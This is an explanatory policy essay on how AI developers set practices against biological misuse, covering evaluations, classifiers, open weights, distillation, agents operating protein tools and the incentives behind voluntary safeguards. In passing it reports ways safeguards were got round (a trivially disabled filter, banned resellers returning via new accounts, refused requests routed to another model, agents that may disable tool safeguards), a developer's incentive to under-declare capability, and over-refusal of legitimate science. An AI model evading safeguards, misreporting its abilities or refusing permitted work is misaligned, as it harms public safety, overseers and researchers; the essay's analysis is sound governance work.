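# The role of AI model developers in setting best practices against biological misuse

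## Biological misuse and the two kinds of AI model that bear on it

AI models now explain the biology literature, plan and troubleshoot experiments, and design proteins and even the genomes of simple viruses. Most of this work serves medicine and basic research, but some of it could also help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the working rules for preventing this have come from the models' developers, meaning the companies, university groups and institutes that train the models and decide how to release them. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, filter users' requests, restrict who may use a model, and keep some material out of training. To judge these rules, readers need a few terms from the older field of laboratory safety and an understanding of two rather different kinds of AI model.

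### Misuse, accidents and dual use

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biological knowledge, tools or materials to cause harm, especially by making or spreading a toxin or a pathogen (an agent, such as a virus or bacterium, that causes disease). The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the convention has no verification protocol. Much of the practical work of prevention therefore falls to whoever controls the knowledge and the materials.

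Laboratories have long distinguished biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety covers the containment practices that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity mostly concerns deliberate harm, and covers the protection of materials, equipment and information against theft, diversion, misuse and intentional release. The glossary of the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) also includes some accidental losses under biosecurity, and its definition of "misuse" covers any illegitimate use that departs from established protocols or treaties, whether or not anyone means harm. WHO treats the two fields as a continuum because some measures, such as keeping an inventory of dangerous samples or restricting who enters a room, serve both.

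Researchers disagree about how much weight to give accidents and deliberate misuse. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, argues that discussion of AI has focused too heavily on misuse. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so the total number of accidents may well rise. Some of these people will be "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose intentions are benign or ambiguous but who work at the margins of normal oversight. Safeguards designed only to detect malice will miss them. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers prioritise pandemic-scale harm when testing models, and acknowledges that this departs from biosafety practice, which focuses more on common, smaller risks. The disagreement is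 limited, because GovAI presents biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence but also wants separate measures against deliberate catastrophe.

Misuse is hard to spot because research and tools can be dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The information that goes into a weapon may also go into a vaccine. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the difficulty with the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. If the scientists could not tell, an outsider reading their questions would have had little chance. Anthropic also describes five worrying research projects that it found on its own service. In one, a researcher was looking for new painkillers with a method that could equally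 have produced incapacitating compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

Some dual-use work deserves more concern than the rest, and American policy has for years singled out "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a large scale. Pannu and colleagues want developers to borrow from that experience, and in particular to ask what a model enables a person to do, not only whether it can discuss a listed pathogen. Lists give clear rules, but they go out of date quickly and cover few new combinations of biological parts.

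### Language models and biological AI tools

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) introduced the usual distinction between large language models and what he named "biological design tools".

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns from large amounts of text and works mainly through text. It can explain a topic at whatever level the user needs, plan a project, and suggest why an experiment failed. According to Sandbrink, it differs from a search engine because it can combine many sources and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but still lacked some of the knowledge and practical troubleshooting skills the work required. The example is only suggestive because, as Sandbrink concedes, the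 cult's programme also failed for other reasons. A language model can also be the core of an agent, a system that adds planning, memory and access to outside software so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Biological AI tools are trained on biological data such as protein sequences, protein structures and genomes. For example, RFdiffusion generates new protein structures to fit a specification. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA), predicts the effects of mutations and generates long stretches of genome. Many authors call these systems "biological design tools", although some only make predictions.

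The wording of a request to a language model often hints at its purpose, so a developer can train the model to decline harmful requests. A biological AI tool typically takes in a sequence or structure and returns another, with no indication of what the user wants the result for. Chan and colleagues conclude that such models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request, and that the methods developers use to control chatbots' behavior transfer poorly to them. Developers therefore have to put safeguards outside the model, by choosing the training data, controlling who has access, and checking outputs. Refusal has limits even in language models. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, a test of protein sequences written by language models, in which a model's readiness to refuse was a poor guide to how risky the sequences were.

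### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink argued that the two kinds of model pose different risks. Language models would mainly give more people access to existing capabilities, while biological AI tools would mainly extend what the most capable people could do. In the worst case, this would include designing pathogens more harmful than any found in nature. Together, the two kinds of model might give many more people access to the extended capabilities. In 2023 he described all of these risks as largely speculative.

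Three years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, called the same two dangers "lowering barriers to entry" and "raising the ceiling of harm". It examines what happens when agents operate biological AI tools. A person using such a tool unaided has to know which one suits the task, run it from a command line, prepare the inputs correctly, interpret technical outputs, and often write scripts that pass results from one tool to the next. An agent can help with each of these steps, which lowers the barrier even if the language model adds nothing to biological science. Agents also raise the ceiling where they help experts search larger design spaces, optimise several properties with less trial and error, or build better tools.

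The pairing of one kind of model with one kind of danger no longer holds very well, and Sandbrink expected it to weaken. He noted that biological AI tools would also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing, and that language models with further training on biological data might become the strongest design tools. As a sign of this, Chan and colleagues report that Claude has autonomously designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory experiments validated them. The distinction is still useful, mainly because the safeguards available to a developer depend on the kind of model.

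A review by Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. In the closest result, a team used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with a model than with the other resources available. The review found uplift mostly in computer work and much less in laboratory work.

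### From an idea to a harmful agent

A biological design on a computer cannot harm anyone unless someone makes it in a laboratory. A would-be attacker therefore has to pass through several stages, and different people control each one. The table simplifies the division of responsibilities that Chan and colleagues propose.

| Stage | What it involves | Where a developer can act | Who else holds a control |
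|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Finding and understanding relevant knowledge | Refusals, filters and monitoring in language models | Research funders, scientific publishers |
| Design | Choosing or altering a biological sequence | Training data, access to tools, checks on outputs | Cloud computing companies |
| Materials | Obtaining DNA, organisms and equipment | Indirectly, by supporting checks that others run | DNA makers, equipment manufacturers, export authorities |
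| Laboratory work | Making, testing and producing the agent | Limits on troubleshooting help and on agents that run equipment | Laboratories, operators of automated facilities, regulators |
| Release | Spreading the agent | Hardly at all | Public-health agencies, which detect and respond |

AI developers have the most influence over the first two rows. They have little control over materials, because DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders and customers, is done by the companies that make synthetic DNA.

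Laboratory work is a middle case. Much of its difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, and Sandbrink divides this into types that AI should affect to different degrees. A chatbot can do little to teach physical skills such as pipetting. It may help more with small undocumented adjustments that an expert could explain if asked, and with knowledge scattered across several specialisms. AI can also automate some of this work. In one set of experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, scripts from an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot that assembled DNA correctly. When an AI agent runs the equipment, its developer regains some influence over a stage that the laboratory would otherwise control. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, holds that no single entity can manage these risks alone.

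### Who the developers are, and what they release

The developers of the two kinds of model differ greatly in number and resources. Training a leading language model costs so much that only a few large companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For biological AI tools, Chan and colleagues report an analysis that counted 1,107 across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. That implies hundreds of developers, many of them academic groups or small firms with little or no safety staff.

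The two groups of developers also tend to release their models differently. The large companies mostly offer their best models as a hosted service, which means the model stays on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can then run a classifier (a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers, and flags or blocks those in a restricted category), keep records, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. It can also use managed access, which limits the model, or a less restricted version of it, to users who meet stated criteria.

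With open weights, by contrast, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and train it further. Some language models are released this way, and openness is common among biological AI tools. Of the 57 leading tools that the same analysis examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open, though the last figure rests on a small number of tools. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it. This fits the view of Chan and colleagues that developers often choose openness by default, without weighing the risk.

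Releasing a model's weights openly puts the fewest obstacles in the way of further research and, as Sandbrink acknowledges, can help outsiders understand the model's risks. But users can then remove the safeguards and share the altered model, and the developer can no longer monitor use, suspend access or recall the model. Leaving data out of training still gives some protection after release, though further training can partly fill the gap, so Chan and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that every safeguard becomes unenforceable once the weights are public. Whether the lost safeguards matter in a given case depends on what a malicious user could already do with published sequences and a search engine, which Chan and colleagues regard as an open question.

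### Four kinds of rule

The rules that developers write, sign or obey differ in how firmly they bind.

A best practice is a way of working that practitioners recommend to one another. It is not a promise and has no legal force of its own. For example, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers monitor agents differently from chatbots, because the warning signs may be spread across software calls, code and data access rather than appear in a single exchange.

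More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological AI models, have voluntarily pledged to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release. Two of the signatories co-wrote the paper by Pannu and colleagues. But a pledge to evaluate does not settle how to do it, and Pannu and colleagues observe that the industry had no common approach to evaluating biological AI models.

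A technical standard would set out the method in enough detail for different organisations to apply it and compare their results. A standard for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse is still a proposal. In June 2026 GovAI published a report that aimed to move developers towards a common one.

Law binds developers whether they agree or not. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most powerful ones, to assess and mitigate biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that a voluntary Code of Practice specifies how signatories can meet this duty and also informs how the European Commission judges companies that have not signed. Providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document the risk, so developers' own practices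 still determine a good part of what the legal obligation involves.

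## The argument that developers are best placed to act

There is a practical case for leaving developers so much discretion. A company that has just trained a model knows it better than any official does, and can act on that knowledge the same day. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers know first what a model can do.
2. They control its training data, its weights and access to it.
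3. They see how people use it.
4. They can change a practice in days, while public rules take years.
5. Whoever has these powers should set the practice.

If all five premises hold, developers should write the rules for their own models. The first four are factual claims, but the fifth is a judgement about authority, which someone could reject while accepting the other four.

Both public bodies and companies have made parts of this argument. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focuses on a model's initial developers, on the grounds that they "have the most insight into model design characteristics, development process, and baseline capabilities" and control how the model first reaches other people. The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls some large developers "well-positioned"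 to evaluate what their agents can do with biological AI tools. The AI Alliance, which defends open-source development, accepts a narrower version of the argument. It asked NIST either to cover everyone in the supply chain or to limit the guidelines to risks that developers are "uniquely positioned to mitigate".

How well the premises hold depends on the developer. For example, a hosting company might serve a language model over the internet and keep the weights private, while an open-weight company might train a similar model and publish the weights. A university group might build a protein design tool and, as is common in its field, post the code and weights for anyone to download.

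### Knowing what a model can do

A developer can test a model before anyone else has used it and with the filters switched off, which outsiders usually cannot do. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models for RAND, a policy research organisation. On one task they could not properly measure two models that they expected to be among the most capable, because refusals and content filters blocked most of the attempts. Early knowledge matters even more for models that are still in training. Anita Cicero, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) that "we need to listen to the AI developers" about what the next generation might be capable of.

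A developer's lead over outsiders does not last long once a model is public. RAND published its results in late June 2026 on models released between February and April. A company that releases open weights loses most of its advantage on the day of release, because outsiders can then retrain the model as well as query it.

A more serious objection is that developers may understand their models without understanding the threat. Whether an ability is dangerous depends on what a would-be attacker lacks, and developers may have no way to find out. Although NIST's guidelines put developers at the centre, they concede that information about biological weapons "may be closely guarded" and that a company may have neither the expertise to assess the risk nor access to people who have it. They give government agencies the task of coordinating work on sensitive risks in classified settings. They also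 note that a realistic rehearsal of an attack may be too dangerous or unethical to run.

Even the company hosting a model has become less sure what its own model can do. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. There is also no agreed threshold for judging test results. Chan and colleagues found that neither developers nor policymakers had set clear and consistently applied boundaries around the capabilities that matter most.

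The gap is wider for the university group. Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories, has been home to widely used protein design tools such as RFdiffusion. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (2024) on behalf of people associated with the consortium. They say that any meaningful test requires an understanding of plausible attackers, and that such an assessment is "beyond our purview". They also doubt that one test could serve the whole field, since one tool takes in a protein backbone and returns sequences while another takes a sequence and returns a structure. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that safeguards built into such tools depend on biosecurity experts working alongside the developers. A small laboratory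 seldom has a biosecurity expert on its staff.

The first premise is therefore true of capability for a while, but much weaker for risk. The hosting company can hire people with some of the expertise it lacks, though it can't get the classified part that way. The university group can explain exactly how accurate its tool is, but may have nobody who can judge whether that accuracy would help an attacker.

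### Controlling the model

All three developers choose what goes into training and whether to release the model. NIST gives weight to these early choices because they affect every product later built on the model. After release, only the developer that hosts its model keeps control of it.

In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) listed 25 measures against the misuse of biological AI tools. Two of the seven they thought most promising, controlled access through a hosted service and checks on users' identity, are incompatible with fully open weights, which would also undermine many of the others. They cite the precedent of an image generator whose users could disable its safety filter with a trivial edit. The main decision for an open-weight company is therefore whether to release a model's weights, because after release it can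 make improvements only in its next model.

In principle the university group could control access to its tool by hosting it and keeping the weights, but much of that control depends on funding. Moulange and colleagues warn that hosting can be too expensive for small non-commercial developers, who also lack the funds and skills to secure their systems against theft. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) therefore calls on funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures.

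Even the hosting company controls only its own model, and someone else may build another with the same abilities. One way to do so is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to an unauthorised distillation campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, but its technical findings about distillation do not depend on who ran the campaign. In Anthropic's research, a model distilled from a stronger one could gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. The original model's safeguards did not carry over.

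Ordinary competition has a similar effect. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, tests how readily models refuse dangerous biological questions. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of them, while the most capable closed models were only about four months ahead in ability. If that estimate is right, a hosting company's restrictions mainly provide a delay of a few months. That delay may be worth having, particularly if others use it to prepare, but it is much less than the second premise seems to imply.

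### Seeing how people use it

Anthropic makes the strongest claim for this premise. It argues that as use of AI spreads, providers will keep gaining "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Its evidence includes the five biological cases it published in September 2026 and a sweep of 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions. In the sweep, the company found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. An outside inspector probably could not have compiled such a list. Anthropic observes that governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have had to piece together information about conventional weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

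Developers' view of how their models are used has large gaps, though, as the same cases show. Some researchers reached Claude through resellers, so Anthropic could not see who they were. Some traffic ran under "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider keeps no record of the content. One platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to answer to a competitor's model, where Anthropic could not follow them. Each provider sees only the part of a project that passes through its own service, and a careful user can make sure that no part looks alarming. Seeing more would require keeping more records, which would reduce customers' confidentiality. Anthropic now considers a basic level of data retention necessary for offering advanced biological abilities safely.

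Developers see very little beyond their own services. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an incentive to stress their competence, acknowledges that they "are not positioned to monitor the broader ecosystem of biological tools". The open-weight company sees only users who choose its hosted version over a private copy. The university group sees almost nothing once people download its tool. Even if it ran a web server, it would see only sequences and structures, which do not reveal a user's purpose.

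### Changing a practice quickly

Recent American experience supports the claim that governments are slow to make rules. An executive order of October 2023 gave the government nine months to produce guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risk of misuse. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported the first draft in the summer of 2024, with comments open until 9 September. The second draft followed in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on it until 15 March. The guidance was still a draft more than sixteen months after the order, and even the final version would be voluntary.

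Developers can act far faster than NIST, though some measures take longer than days. They can close an account immediately, but a new filter takes longer because they have to build it and check that it does not block too much legitimate work. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse from the preceding eight months, including weapons engineering. By then the company had already launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development, so its response took months at most.

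The people a company is trying to stop also move quickly. After Anthropic banned one biology-related reseller operation in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was developing its platform through newly registered accounts within weeks. The episode suggests that a fast response is not always enough to keep an operator out, although it does not favour slow rules either, because a regulator would have fared no better with that operator.

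A single company can act quickly, although one that releases open-weight models can change only its next release and cannot recall the last one. A whole field moves more slowly. Moulange and colleagues expected agreement on best practice for biological AI tools to come slowly because so many groups would have to take part. They contrasted this with the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, which at first involved only seven firms.

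A developer can loosen a practice as quickly as it can tighten one. Google DeepMind at first published its protein model AlphaFold 3 without the weights. After an open letter from scientists, an employee announced that the company would release them within six months. Curtis and colleagues report that the reversal raised doubts about why the company had withheld the weights. A public rule would have been slower to change, but anyone wanting to change it would normally have had to give reasons.

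### Would regulators do any better?

Whether developers are best placed to act depends on how their weaknesses compare with those of other actors. Moulange and colleagues identified four difficulties that regulators, the most obvious alternative, would face with biological AI tools. Developers cannot overcome some of these difficulties either.

The first difficulty is separating harmful tools from permissible ones. At the time there was no agreed definition of a biological tool "of concern", and a badly drawn rule would burden useful science. Developers face the same dual-use problem. Curtis and colleagues point out that cancer treatments have to destroy particular human cells, and that gene therapy involves modifying viruses to reach particular tissues. It helps that developers know their own tools' functions in detail, but they do not know which functions would matter to an attacker, and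 they cannot learn this by becoming more familiar with the tools.

Regulators also cannot rely on controlling computing power. Training a leading language model takes so many advanced chips that officials can hope to notice, but a biological model can take far fewer. RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein structures, was trained on eight graphics processors in four weeks, which Moulange and colleagues estimate cost about $10,000. They also estimate that the training took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while the 2023 executive order required reports on biological models only above 10²³, roughly 270 times as many. Developers do not have the problem of detecting training runs, since they know what they are training. But if a tool costs only $10,000 to train, another competent group can probably rebuild whatever the first developer withholds.

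The third difficulty is that the developers are scattered across academic laboratories and start-ups in many countries. A regulator has to keep track of them all, and work can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Individual groups can still behave well, but the dispersal also makes it hard for the community to establish a common standard, because persuading hundreds of groups is about as laborious as regulating them, and the community cannot compel those who decline. Scientists can, however, reach one another more easily than officials can reach them. Moulange and colleagues suggest working out best practice through academic conferences and collaborations such as Rosetta Commons, and an official would find it hard to create anything equivalent.

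Finally, a developer can decide not to publish a tool openly, whereas a regulator could stop publication only with a power such as licensing, which Moulange and colleagues list as an option. After publication, both are about equally helpless. American export controls exempt much published software and "fundamental research", though it is unclear exactly how they apply to these tools. Nearly all open-source licences disclaim liability for misuse, which would complicate any attempt to hold developers responsible in court.

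The developer's main advantage over the regulator is therefore in the period before release. The hosting company can extend that period indefinitely by keeping the weights private. The university group has only a short period before release, when it has no biosecurity adviser and has good scientific reasons to publish.

### When an agent operates someone else's tool

So far each developer has been responsible for its own model. That becomes harder when a general-purpose agent from one developer operates an open biological tool from another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the combination may have abilities that evaluating either part alone does not reveal. Neither developer then starts with the knowledge assumed in the first premise.

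The RAND test by Lee and colleagues, published in June 2026, measured how far agents could get in the early stages of such work. It covered four closed models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. One part used 61 questions to test whether agents could pick a suitable tool. Of these, 32 asked in the abstract which tool performs a certain function, and the other 29 described a biological design task that carried some risk. The agents could search the web and received each question in two formats, one with a list of 53 tools to choose from and one without a list. The team ran each model on the full set three times.

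On the plain questions, many models scored at or near 80% in both formats. On the scenarios, many scores fell to between about 30% and 70%. Refusals and filters explain part of the drop, especially among closed models, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The scenarios were written separately from the plain questions and may have been harder, so the gap does not measure how much the added context lowered the scores.

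The other part tested whether agents could operate a tool. The researchers gave them basic demonstration tasks and the code for two existing tools, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of the instructions. Many of the models that agreed to proceed succeeded often, but few succeeded every time, and failed attempts often resulted from a single mistake. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. On a task involving a harmless fluorescent protein, the open-weight models performed about as well as the closed ones, but the task was too simple to reveal a gap between the best models.

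These results cover only the first steps. The researchers installed the tools in advance, made nothing in a laboratory and did not check whether the designed proteins would work. They also had no human comparison group, so the test does not measure uplift. But it probably understates what agents can do. Nobody answered the agents' questions or corrected their mistakes, and Lee and colleagues think that even minor corrections might have made them considerably more reliable. The test also predates newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

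Where a company hosts the agent, the first four premises favour following that company's practice on how the agent uses the tool. The university group that published the tool can no longer restrict it and cannot see the agent at work. The company can see both the request in ordinary language and the commands that the agent sends to the tool. It can demand extra authorisation, keep a log or bring in a human reviewer, all of which the Frontier Model Forum suggests for higher-risk work. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, because a capable agent may ignore or disable them. The tool's developer remains responsible for deciding what to train on, what to release and what to disclose about the risks, since only it could make those decisions. Moulange and colleagues propose that developers publish an impact statement with each model,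 explaining why they believe the release is safe. An agent's developer could use these statements to decide which tools need extra care.

A drawback of this arrangement is that it puts scientists under the policy of a company that had no part in making the tool. In the RAND test, Claude Opus 4.7 lost marks even on the plain questions because answers were blocked, and a few of its attempts at the harmless protein task were also blocked. The blocks on the protein task occurred only when the model ran inside Cursor, a commercial coding agent, and not when it ran inside the researchers' own agent software. The company that builds the software around a model may therefore share the responsibility. From the developer's side, the AI Alliance objects to rules that would require model developers to "micromanage the downstream uses of models", which it considers contrary to the principles of open source.

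The arrangement also fails completely when an open-weight agent operates an open tool on a private computer, because neither developer can see or stop what happens. Users who have been refused by a hosted agent can switch to this combination. The only remaining safeguards are the decisions both developers made before release and the checks that other people run later, especially on orders for synthetic DNA. The Frontier Model Forum points to such later checks for this reason.

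### Able to act, entitled to decide

The fifth premise shifts the argument from what developers can do to what they should be allowed to decide. This shift is partly sound, because someone who can prevent a grave harm at modest sacrifice ought to do so when nobody else can. For example, a hosting company that finds a customer planning something dangerous should act without waiting for a law that requires it. On this reading, the four factual premises create a duty that is greatest for the developer with the most power.

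Setting a practice requires deciding how much risk the public should bear, how much useful research to give up to reduce that risk, and which scientists count as legitimate. Knowing a model well does not answer these questions, and most of the people affected are neither the developer's employees nor its customers. The developer also has a conflict of interest, since it profits from release.

When Curtis and colleagues surveyed the Rosetta community, respondents disagreed widely about whether safety or security ever justifies restricting a protein design tool. Most did not believe the justifications that developers had given for such restrictions. The survey reached people at one conference and then others in the community online, so it does not show what biologists in general think, and the respondents may have been wrong about the developers' motives. But they had no way to check those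 motives, and a developer's technical ability does not provide one. Curtis and colleagues ask developers to be open about how they make such decisions and to consult the scientists affected.

Proposals for dividing the authority differ in how much they leave to developers. NIST's draft leaves them a great deal. It sets seven objectives, which organisations may meet "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks". Smith, Rose and colleagues take a middle position in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper on biological AI tools written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They want the government to assess the risks and write the guidelines, then seek voluntary commitments from developers. They think nobody yet understands the risks or the remedies well enough to design binding regulation of the right scope.

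In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) welcome protein designers' voluntary commitments as a crucial first step but call them "necessary but insufficient". They want governments to evaluate models and impose measures if needed. Cicero, who urged people to listen to AI developers, co-wrote the paper. Her two positions are consistent, because developers' early knowledge is a reason to hear them first but does not oblige anyone to accept their decision.

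Such a division would use what developers are good at. Public authorities, which can draw on classified knowledge and must answer to the people at risk, would decide what level of protection is required. The hosting company would choose the means and revise them as often as needed. Changing who decides would do little by itself for the university group. It is already free to decide almost everything about its tool, but it lacks the money and expert advice to act on a decision to restrict it.

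## Incentives, authority and the record of self-regulation

Even if developers can restrict their models, leaving the rules to them makes sense only if they have reason to choose strict practices and the right to choose for everyone. Three earlier attempts at self-regulation, in genetics, DNA synthesis and the chemical industry, provide some evidence on both points.

### Reasons for caution and reasons against it

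Reputation is probably the strongest commercial reason for caution. If someone used a model in a biological attack, its developer would lose customers and might face a ban, and its competitors would suffer too. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that when self-regulation fails, the harm often falls on the whole industry. Because the harm is shared, each firm has an interest in how the others behave, but a careless firm bears only part of the damage it does.

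Liability also encourages developers to be careful, though less reliably. Victims would struggle to prove that a particular conversation contributed to an attack. No company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, so the prospect of being sued deters less than the size of the harm would justify. Fear of regulation can also make firms careful, since a credible voluntary code may persuade legislators to hold off, but only while legislators seem likely to act.

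Safeguards, however, cost developers money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that classifiers that block answers related to biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of the company's models, which reduces its profit margin. He adds that some competitors run similar classifiers and others do not, and that nothing obliges any company to keep them.

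Filters also block some ordinary questions from paying scientists. A biologist who is refused notices at once and can move to a competitor, but nobody can observe an attack that a filter prevented. A company that watches its sales will therefore see much more evidence that its filters are too strict than that they are too lax.

A university group, unlike a company, is rewarded mostly with scientific credit, which grows as other laboratories use and cite its tool. They do that most readily when they can download it. If the group withholds the weights, a rival group may publish something similar and collect the citations. Colleagues may also object in public, as they did when Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its weights. The group has few commercial reasons for caution, because it has no customers to lose and its licence usually disclaims liability.

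Some of these pressures push companies towards too much caution. The public would blame a company for an attack aided by its model, but hardly anyone would blame it if a vaccine arrived late because a filter had blocked the research. A large company with risk-averse lawyers may well refuse too many legitimate requests.

Incentives affect what a company reports as well as what it does. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, finding that a model had reached a higher capability level would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic itself argued that this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached that level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI, 2026).

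### When a safeguard depends on rivals

Amodei worries that companies may fall into a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each saves money by removing its classifiers although all would be better off if everyone kept them. To see when this happens, suppose that firms A and B sell similar models and each must decide whether to run a filter costing 5 units. Each filter in use is worth 3 units to each firm because it makes an attack less likely, and an attack would bring lawsuits and harsh regulation on both. If outsiders discover that just one of the firms has no filter, that firm loses 3 units in customers and reputation. The table gives the result for firm A, using these invented numbers.

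| Firm A's choice | B runs its filter | B drops its filter |
|---|---|---|
| A runs its filter | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| A drops its filter and outsiders notice | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| A drops its filter and nobody notices | 3 | 0 |

If outsiders would notice, A does best by copying B. When B keeps its filter, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping it. When B has no filter, A gets −2 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both firms prefer that both keep their filters, but either will drop its own if it expects the other to.

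If nobody would notice a developer dropping the filter, A and B face a true prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by dropping the filter whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 0, when they could have had 1 by both keeping it.

In the assurance game, an industry agreement only has to convince each firm that the other will keep its filter, because neither gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone changes nothing, because each firm gains 2 units by cheating. The agreement only works if someone can detect a missing filter and a firm that is caught loses more than it gained.

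The agreement must also cover enough of the market. If a third firm offers an equally capable model without a filter, attackers can use that one, and the filters at A and B protect everyone less. Once each filter is worth less than 2.5 units to each firm, A and B would both be better off with no filters. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, a lag short enough to weaken any agreement among the hosting companies alone.

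A firm that wants to prevent an attack for its own sake will accept some loss. Amodei says that Anthropic runs its classifiers because it believes this is right, and the company's written policy partly supports him. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing biological safeguards whatever its rivals do. The more expensive measures are conditional. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights now appears only among the company's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level of capability can make such a case, it promises to match their protection and to delay its model until it has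 done so. Anthropic argues that without such conditions "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

OpenAI wrote a similar condition into its framework in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Such clauses are reasonable in an assurance game, where no firm should have to bear the burden alone. But they also give every company an excuse to weaken its safeguards, since some competitor will nearly always have weaker ones.

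Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, and they would rather a company admit its limits than make promises it will not keep. But they also conclude that if only joint action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic itself says that third-party governance of all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Regulation would also serve its commercial interest, because a rule that imposed the cost of classifiers on every developer would remove a disadvantage Anthropic now bears. This does not weaken the argument, but it is a reason to check the 5% figure, which comes from the company.

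### Who may decide which biology gets done

Even a company with perfect incentives would make decisions that affect people who never agreed to them. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) writes that the voluntary accord leading AI companies signed with President Trump in 2026 largely leaves the companies to decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

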